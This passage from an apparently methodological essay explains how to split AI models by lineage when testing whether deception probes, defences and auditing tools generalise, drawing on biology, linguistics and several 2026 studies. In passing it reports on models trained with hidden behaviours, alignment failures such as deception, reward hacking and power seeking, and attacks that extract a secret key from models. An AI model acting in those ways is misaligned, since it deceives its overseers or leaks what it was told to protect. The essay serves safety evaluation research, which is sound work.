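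The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data many times with replacement, does no better. Redrawing individual models ignores the lineages. If whole lineages are redrawn instead, only ten different draws of three are possible, and their averages range from 12 to 24. The usual 95% interval is therefore exactly 12 to 24, the range from the worst lineage to the best. A range like this misses the median of the lineage distribution a quarter of the time, because that is how often three lineages chosen at random all fall on the same side of it.

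Three lineages are too few even for a simple count of successes. If a method had no effect, and each lineage were equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all three would improve one time in eight. With five lineages, all five would improve about 3% of the time. With fewer than five, reporting the result for each lineage is more honest than attaching an interval to the average.

### Splitting whole lineages

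A split by lineage takes four steps:

1. List all the development and held-out models, along with every ancestor that appears in the records.
2. Link each model to its parents, and link any two models whose weights give a p-value below a strict threshold, such as one in a million.
3. Put models in the same group if a chain of links connects them.
4. Assign each group entirely to development or entirely to the held-out set.

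Applied to nine models whose origins are known, the first three steps give four groups.

| Shared ancestor | Models |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
| Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B v1.5, CodeLlama-7B, Llemma-7B |
| Mistral 7B | Monarch-7B, SOLAR-10.7B |
| None | OLMo 7B |

When models are grouped by chains of links, a test that misses the link between two related models may still put them in the same group by linking both to a third. But a single false link merges two whole groups, so it is worth rechecking any link that is the only connection between two groups.

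If a team develops its method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only six of the other eight models in this table are strictly held out, and they come from three lineages. If the team also tunes the method on Vicuna, only three models from two lineages are left. It is therefore better to choose development models from as few lineages as the method allows, although a method developed on a single lineage may depend more on that lineage's quirks.

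Most merges need no special treatment because their parents nearly always share a base. Spliced models and vision-language models are harder to group when their parts come from two lineages. Following the third step literally would put both lineages in one group, so one hybrid could disqualify many models.

The sensible choice depends on how the team uses the hybrid. If the hybrid is a development model, the team should keep both parents' lineages out of the held-out set, because models from either lineage are related to it. If the team only wants to test on the hybrid, it can form the groups without the hybrid. The hybrid then counts as related to the development models if any of them belong to either parent's lineage. Otherwise, it is a legitimate held-out model, but the team shouldn't count it as an extra lineage.

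Models with an unknown base should form a separate category. Counting them as related to the development models could hide a success or failure on new weights.

A fixed split uses each lineage for either development or testing, but a team can use every lineage for both by leaving out one at a time. The team develops its method on the other lineages, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until it has tested on every lineage. With the nine models above, this takes four rounds of development. In each round, the team has to redo every choice that depended on the models' results, including thresholds and the choice between methods. Its members can't forget what they learned from seeing all the models, so the last check should still use a lineage that nobody on the team has worked with.

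The rounds are not independent either, because their development sets overlap. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) applies a standard correction for this in ordinary cross-validation. With 50 splits that each hold out a tenth of the models, the correction makes the intervals 2.6 times as wide. The rounds also evaluate how the team develops methods, rather than the version it finally releases. That version is developed on all the lineages, so it has no held-out test of its own.

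### What leaving out whole families cost

Three 2026 studies measured how much worse their methods worked on held-out model families. All three predict benchmark scores, mostly for ability, and group models by family name or developer, so they give only a rough idea of how much worse a safety method would work when models are split by lineage.

Smola runs a new model on a few benchmarks and predicts its scores on the rest, using correlations from earlier models. Smola measures accuracy with $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) predicts a model's score on a whole benchmark from a tenth of its questions. *MODELLENS* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.62 million public results to rank models for a given dataset without running them.

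| Study and measure | Family represented in training | Family left out |
|---|---|---|
| Smola, $R^2$ on MMLU, a knowledge test | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Smola, $R^2$ on MTEB, tests of text-embedding models | 0.767 | 0.621 |
| Smola, $R^2$ on HELM Lite, a general test suite | 0.719 | 0.382 |
| Smola, $R^2$ on a set merged from nine leaderboards | 0.614 | 0.663 |
| Bowyer and colleagues, typical error (lower is better) | 1.90 | 1.92 |
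| Bowyer and colleagues, rank correlation | 0.814 | 0.798 |
| Cai and colleagues, quality of the top ten (1 is perfect) | 0.761 | 0.723 |
| Cai and colleagues, rank correlation over the full list | 0.157 | −0.075 |

The losses range from almost nothing to about half of the explained variation. Smola found a loss on eight of 11 datasets and a gain on the other three. The first column pools all the models and the second gives each family equal weight, so the gains don't mean that unseen families are easier to predict. Smola gives no confidence intervals for the family results because there are so few families.

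Changes in benchmark selection explain little of the loss from leaving out a family. On MMLU, Smola's recommended method chose the same five subjects whichever family was missing, and on HELM Lite and MTEB its selections barely changed. The large losses on HELM Lite and MTEB came from models that differed from the ones in training. A safety team could make a similar check by comparing the methods it develops with and without each lineage.

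The small loss on MMLU is probably an underestimate. Smola assigned families by searching model names for strings such as "llama", and notes that fine-tunes with uninformative names stayed in the training set. "Solar" and "mistral" were also separate MMLU families, although Upstage built SOLAR-10.7B from Mistral 7B, so leaving out one kept its relatives in training. Solar was still the worst predicted of the eight families, so having relatives in training evidently did not make a family easy to predict.

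Bowyer and colleagues may have had a similar leak. They left out five families, one for each random split, with labels such as "meta-llama" and "ibm-granite". These look like publisher names. If so, Llama fine-tunes from other publishers could have stayed in the training pool. The error for the left-out families also has a margin of about 0.18, so the measured increase of 0.02 is compatible with no real increase or a moderate one.

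Cai and colleagues ran the most drastic test, removing 13 families at once, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, to avoid leaks between them. The actual best model appeared in the top ten 78% of the time, compared with 77% before the removal, but the order of the full list became no better than chance. The quality of the top ten was unchanged for Yi but fell by 0.17 for DeepSeek.

However, their comparison model had trained on all the data, including the removed families' results. Its advantage therefore comes both from training on those families and from training on some of the test answers. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of results at random from its training data.

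Scores on ability benchmarks are also unusually easy to carry over to new families. Two underlying dimensions explain 90% of the variation across the 57 MMLU subjects in Smola's data, because a model that does well in one subject usually does well in the others. There is no reason to expect such a simple pattern in the direction a model uses to represent deception, so the small performance drops in this table shouldn't reassure anyone testing a probe.

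Differences in model strength also matter. When Bowyer and colleagues developed their method on the weaker half of the models and tested it on the strongest 30%, the typical error rose from 1.93 to 11.36. A held-out set with entirely separate lineages but no models stronger than the development models would not have revealed this failure.

### Lessons from biology and linguistics

Biologists and linguists have studied the same problem for much longer. Related species inherit traits from a common ancestor, and related languages inherit sounds and grammar, so a feature found in forty related languages may have arisen only once. Macklin-Cordes and Round (2022), in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, trace the problem to Francis Galton, who raised it for human societies in 1889.

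Both fields first tried to solve it by sampling, for instance by taking one language from each family. This resembles a strict split by lineage and had similar drawbacks. Researchers had to discard most of their data, and the remaining samples were often too small for statistical analysis. The sampled items also weren't fully independent, since languages from different families may have influenced each other or share an unidentified ancestor.

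In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein found a way to keep all the data by analysing differences between species instead of the species' own values. Two sister species share their history until they split, so any difference between them must have arisen afterwards, independently of the rest of the tree. Four species in two pairs give three independent differences, one within each pair and one between the averages of the pairs. In the simplest model, traits drift at random and the variance of a difference grows in proportion to the time since the split, so the method scales each difference to account for that time.

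Vicuna 7B v1.5 and Llama2-7B-Chat are fine-tunes of the same base model, so their different responses to adversarial triggers must come from what their developers did after pretraining. A set of such pairs from several lineages could show whether safety training predicts how well a defence works, but not the defence's average effect on new models, because subtracting one model's result from the other's removes whatever the results have in common.

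When researchers average across languages, they give less weight to languages that are closely related to others. Macklin-Cordes and Round give an example with three closely related languages, which have 18, 20 and 22 consonants, and a distant fourth with 40. The plain average is 25. Giving the three relatives a weight of 0.2 each and the fourth 0.4 raises it to 28. They describe two established ways to calculate such weights from a tree, and suggest comparing the results, since one depends more heavily on the oldest and least certain splits.

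They also answer the objection that the tree may be wrong by pointing out that an analysis without a tree still assumes one, in which all the languages split at the same moment. Likewise, averaging 12 models without looking at their lineages in effect assumes 12 separate bases. A rough grouping by lineage is usually closer to the truth.

In *Computational Typology*, Jäger (2026) analyses the same data in three ways to show what a tree adds to plain grouping. Among 1,182 languages, those with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds. The correlation is 0.39 if the languages are treated as independent. When Jäger groups them by family, the correlation is 0.58 between families but essentially zero within them (−0.07). Plain grouping was therefore enough to show that the overall correlation is misleading, and using the tree led to the same conclusion. Jäger concludes that a common cause,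 probably connected with geography, explains the pattern.

The second case needed the tree. Languages that use more prefixes also tend to have prepositions. When Jäger grouped 422 languages by family, the correlation within families was 0.50, but the 95% interval ran from −0.67 to 0.98, too wide to show whether the correlation was positive or negative. With the tree, the correlation was 0.35, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.62. The tree helps because plain grouping treats Spanish as equally close to Portuguese and to Greek, and assumes that languages are equally closely related in every family. In both cases, grouping by family greatly improved the statistical fit, and the tree improved it further by a smaller amount.

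Model lineages have this kind of internal structure too. Llemma, for example, should resemble its parent CodeLlama more than it resembles Vicuna v1.5. But a tree of models needs branch lengths, and there is no good way to measure them. The amount of further training, the distance between weights and the change in behaviour can imply different lengths. Merges and distillation also add connections that a tree can't represent, as word borrowing does between languages.

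Tree-based methods are also hard to use with few models. According to Macklin-Cordes and Round, one common measure of how strongly related species resemble each other becomes unreliable with fewer than 20 species, and another needs more than 50. A tree could be worth the effort for a leaderboard with hundreds of derivatives, but grouping by lineage gets most of the benefit for a held-out set of ten or twenty models.

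### When a strict split leaves few models

Strict splits may leave hardly any models to test, because few organisations train large models from scratch. Of the 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture that Zhu and colleagues compared, 12 descend from Llama 2 7B. A team that developed its method on Llama 2 would lose more than half of them as test models. The problem is worse for methods that need a particular size or type of model, or access to the weights.

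The objection is correct about the number of models, but the loss of information is smaller than it implies. If $r$ is 0.8, those 12 models provide only as much information as 1.2 unrelated ones, and their evidence about new bases was biased anyway. Keeping them in the average would make the test look larger but not much more informative.

The team can still use its results by reporting related and unrelated models separately, with the number of lineages next to the number of models. In the first example, it would report a gain of 30 points on six models that share the development model's base, and 10 points on four models from, say, three other lineages. It would report models with an unknown base on a separate line. Readers who only want to use the method on new derivatives of the same base can rely on the first figure, and everyone else can use the second.

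A gap of 20 points between the two figures suggests that the method depends on something the related models share. Comparing models of similar size and safety training would help to show whether the shared factor is their weights.

Even with separate reporting, a team with only two unrelated bases has only two results, too few to give a reliable estimate for the next ten bases. The team can add lineages by including smaller models trained from scratch, such as OLMo and Pythia, or by training some itself, as Tang and colleagues did to study subliminal learning. But a method that works on several small models may still fail on a much stronger one.

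## Judging published claims about held-out models

Few papers sort their held-out models by lineage, so readers often have to do it themselves. Five questions help:

1. What do the researchers expect to generalise, and to which new models?
2. Which models did they use to build, tune or select it? This includes any model whose score influenced a choice.
3. Does each held-out model share weights with a development model, or with another held-out model? "Unknown" is an acceptable answer, and a different brand name doesn't settle the matter.
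4. What supports those answers: developers' documents, a weight test, an output test, or only the models' names?
5. What was the result for each lineage? If the paper gives a result for every model, readers can regroup them.

The answer to the first question determines how much the third one matters. A shared base is a serious concern for a probe, but probably a minor one for readable prompts like those in *Jailbreak Distillation*. The third question is easier to answer for the Claudini study of March 2026, on automated search for attack algorithms, because it names the base models of both its development and held-out models.

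### Recipes rerun on larger models

Chen and colleagues report that the methods their AI agents found for reducing ten alignment failures in small open models also work on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic repeats that figure in its public summary without naming the larger models. Figure labels in the August version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), name them, but the text doesn't.

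| Development model | Larger model | Size ratio | Failures | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7 | Hallucination | Shared weights |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 | Prompt injection, sycophancy, reward hacking | Same family, shared weights unknown |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 4.5 | Deception | Same family, shared weights unknown |
| Phi-4-mini | Phi-4 (14B) | 3.7 | Privacy violation | Same family, shared weights unknown |
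| Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-4 (14B) | 4.7 | Power seeking | Different developers, no known link |
| Olmo-3-7B | Phi-4 (14B) | 2 | Concealing uncertainty, social bias | Different developers, no known link |
| Phi-4-mini | Olmo-3-7B | 1.8 | Jailbreaks | Different developers, no known link |

Only the hallucination test certainly involves shared weights, since Meta pruned the development model, Llama-3.2-3B, from the held-out model, Llama-3.1-8B. The robust weight test could check the Qwen, Gemma and Phi pairs for shared weights, even though the models in each pair differ in size.

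The 4.7 figure comes from a test in which a different developer made the larger model, so it supports the headline claim better than it would if it came from the Llama pair.

The improvement on the hidden benchmark carried over to the larger model for all ten failures. In the multi-turn audits, the retrained larger models were generally safer than the originals. We can't tell from these results whether shared weights helped, because each failure has only one larger model and the failures differ in difficulty. The four successes across developers also involve only two held-out models, Phi-4 for three failures and Olmo for one.

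Running every recipe on all five larger models would give a proper comparison. This would take 38 more training runs, excluding the two cases in which Olmo is the development model, which is few compared with the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. Some runs might be uninformative because the model already does well on the benchmark. When choosing development models, Chen and colleagues avoided that problem by requiring a starting score below 0.9 on every safety benchmark.

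### What transferred to the larger models

A method in this study is a program that trains a model and returns the new weights. To test a method on a larger model, the researchers reran the program on that model. They copied nothing from the small model's weights, so the study is evidence that methods transfer.

The best deception recipe, for example, records the model's own answers to factual questions and trains the model to keep giving those answers when the user applies pressure. It also includes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement in them is true, so that the model learns to correct false statements without rejecting true ones. The training changes only the attention layers. On Gemma-2-2B, the recipe closed 82% of the gap between the original scores and perfect scores on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. Rerunning it on Gemma-2-9B means collecting the 9B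 model's answers and training on those.

About three-quarters of the proposed methods trained on the target model's own outputs, and the rules prohibited training data from larger models. A shared order of hidden units should therefore matter much less here than it would for a probe. It could still matter a little, because the agents used roughly 150 attempts on one model to settle details such as the learning rate and which layers to change. Those choices may suit the model's relatives better than they suit other models.

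The larger models seem to have been unavailable during development. The researchers picked each method by its hidden-benchmark score on the development model, then applied it to the larger one. The table lists Olmo-3-7B as both a development model and a held-out model, but for different failures, and a separate group of agents worked on each failure. Olmo is therefore a fair held-out model for the jailbreak recipe, but not for a claim about the whole system of agents, which had already worked on it.

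Chen and colleagues also ran their agents directly on much larger models. Twelve agents spent a week on GLM-4-32B and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The average audit score, where lower is safer, fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for GLM and from 6.54 to 4.30 for Qwen. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours.

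These three large models are development models because the agents saw their scores and kept adjusting the training. The results are good evidence that the search procedure works on larger models, but they provide no evidence that a recipe found on a 3-billion-parameter model would work on a 72-billion-parameter one. The largest model used in a test of that kind was Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters.

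In one of the study's checks, agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Using several benchmarks at once fixed this problem. In the ten main searches, each group of agents used several benchmarks but only one model. Researchers could apply the same approach to models by repeating a search with two or three unrelated development models and testing whether the resulting recipe works better on a new base model.

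The agents were also related to one another, since they and the monitor that approved their code were all copies of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and judged the audits. Bowkis and colleagues warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that shared weights, training and data make automated research more correlated than human research.

The agents' proposals were very similar. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation. Shared weights are only one possible reason, because the agents also read the same literature survey and one another's results. Whatever the reason, 150 methods this similar amount to far fewer than 150 independent attempts, so it makes sense to record which models did the searching, monitoring and judging.

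### An independent family with a relative in the training set

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how a brand name can obscure a shared base, and how readers can check whether the shared base mattered. In the study, each reasoning model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, both with and without seeing the correct answer first. The researchers kept only the correct solutions and trained a copy of the model on each set. The copies trained on solutions written with the answer in view were less accurate on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, and the penalty is the size of that drop.

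Lee and colleagues found they could predict the penalty before any training. Their predictor is how much more often a model states the answer in the first fifth of its reasoning when it has seen that answer in advance. They fitted a straight line to six models and used it to predict the penalty for Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, which they call "a completely different model family". They predicted a penalty of 17.4 points and observed 17.6.

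| Model | Who pretrained the base | Predictor (points) | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 20.8 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Alibaba | 26.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Alibaba | 26.2 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Alibaba | 11.0 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Alibaba | 9.3 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Meta | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Meta | 17.9 | 17.6 |
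| GLM-Z1-9B | Zhipu AI | 11.1 | 12.2 |

The prediction is based on the first six models in the table, which include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron models also start from Meta's weights, and the name and size of the held-out one suggest that it started from Llama 3.1 8B. The supposedly independent model therefore very probably shares a base model with one of the development models. If the two still have the same architecture, one run of the exact weight test would show whether they do.

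The shared base doesn't seem to have helped the prediction. The two Llama derivatives had very different penalties, 1.2 and 17.6 points. Refitting the line to the other five models in the table gives a prediction of about 17 points for the Nvidia model, which is still close to the observed result. Leaving out the DeepSeek Llama model also hardly changes the correlation across all eight models, which falls from 0.960 to 0.955.

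In a broader check, Lee and colleagues left out one family at a time and predicted its penalties from the rest, with an average error of 2.9 points. They treated DeepSeek as a family, although its three models have bases from Alibaba and Meta. Regrouping the eight models by who pretrained the base gives an average error of about 3.0 points, so the mistaken grouping made almost no difference.

GLM-Z1-9B is a better example of an independent test because it has no known link to the other seven models. The line predicted a penalty of 10.1 points, and the observed penalty was 12.2. That is a good result for a single model, but the prediction bands extended about nine points either way, so a much larger error would also have fallen within them. Six of the eight models also had only one training run for each kind of solution.

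In another experiment, the Nvidia model wrote the solutions and Qwen3-8B was trained on them, and the penalty was 14.8 points. Calling the Nvidia model independent is reasonable there, because the relevant comparison is with Qwen3-8B, and the Nvidia model is a Llama derivative that shares no known weights with it.

### Test sets that share a base on purpose

*AuditBench* deliberately uses Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the base for all 56 of its models, each of which has a hidden behaviour. If the bases varied, an auditor might do better on some models because of their size or original training. Using one base keeps those factors the same, so differences in the results come from the hidden behaviour, the method used to train it in, the auditing tool, or chance.

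The design supports three kinds of claim: that one auditing tool finds more hidden behaviours than another in derivatives of this Llama model, that some training methods hide a behaviour better than others, and that a tool works on new derivatives of the same base. For the last claim, the hidden behaviours should also be new. If a team develops its tool on models that flatter users and then tests it on other models that do the same, the two sets share a behaviour as well as a base.

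The same results are weak evidence about success rates on other bases. Because of the design effect, 56 derivatives of one base could provide little more evidence than one unrelated model. Estimating the correlation that determines this requires models from more than one lineage.

The ranking of the tools may carry over to other bases better than their success rates do. A team could check by training a few of the same behaviours into a second base, such as OLMo, and comparing the tools again. A handful of such models would test the claim about new bases better than another 50 Llama derivatives would.

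*Activation Oracles*, a 2025 study by Karvonen and colleagues, also uses shared bases on purpose. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. The researchers tested whether their oracles could recover information that fine-tuning had added to a model, even though the oracles had never trained on activations from fine-tuned models. Success supports claims about derivatives of a known model, but not about models with unrelated weights.

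### Papers that leave their models unclear

Readers can't trace a model's lineage if they don't know exactly which model the researchers used. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked 72 papers on language models and security for this problem and eight others. The papers appeared at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers read each paper separately, then resolved their disagreements.

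Fifty-three of the papers (73.6%) described their models too vaguely for readers to identify them precisely, and another nine did so for part of their work. None of these papers discussed the problem.

The reviewers also looked for conclusions that went beyond the models tested, such as applying results from a small open model to a large commercial one. They found this in 34 papers (47.2%), though in 19 of them it affected only part of the work and in one it was only likely. Five of the 34 discussed the problem. The 34 include papers that made the more basic mistake of drawing conclusions about other models without testing any, so the 47.2% figure isn't an estimate of how often held-out models share a base with development models.

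Evertz and colleagues then measured how much the missing details can matter. They gave each model version a secret key, told it to protect the key, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one dated version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on the next, and a paper that names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could be referring to either version.

Precision mattered even more for some open models. One distribution of CodeLlama 7B revealed the key in 18.2% of attempts at full precision and 69.5% when its weights were stored in two bits each. Its parent, Llama 2 7B, revealed the key in 6.1% of attempts at full precision. The two copies of CodeLlama differed more from each other than the full-precision copy did from its parent. At four bits, copies from two sources revealed the key in 15.5% and 58.2% of attempts, so stating the precision doesn't fully specify the test.

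Quantisation leaves a model's lineage unchanged, but it can change a safety result. If a team develops a defence on a full-precision model and tests it on a related model quantised to two bits, a failure may be due to the quantisation rather than the base model. Developers also sometimes update a model without renaming it, as Microsoft did with Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct. Evertz and colleagues recommend reporting the exact version, such as a dated identifier, commit ID or date of access, and the quantisation level for open models.

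### A reporting paragraph to adapt

An author can answer all five questions in one paragraph. This example describes an imaginary deception probe with invented results:

> We claim that our probe detects deception both in new derivatives of the base we used and in models with other bases. We built it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (commit [ID], 16-bit weights) and fixed its threshold before testing any other model. For each held-out model, we refitted only the step that converts activations to a common form, using harmless text. Two of the seven held-out models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, share weights with the development model. Four have no known link to it and come from three lineages: Vicuna 7B v1.5 and CodeLlama-7B (both from Llama 2 7B), SOLAR-10.7B (from Mistral 7B) and OLMo 7B (trained from scratch). The base of the seventh, ExampleChat-8B, is unknown, because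 its developer doesn't name one and our weight test was inconclusive. We checked the developers' documents on 3 November 2026 and compared all seven models' weights with those of the development model, using a test that allows for different sizes. Only the two known relatives matched. The probe caught 88% and 91% of deceptive answers in the related models. In the unrelated lineages it caught 70% (Llama 2, averaged over two models), 64% (Mistral) and 59% (OLMo), or 64% on average with each lineage counted once. It caught 75% in ExampleChat-8B. We tested 500 human-labelled deceptive answers per model. We give no confidence interval for the average across lineages, because three are too few to estimate one reliably. The appendix lists the commit ID and precision of every model.
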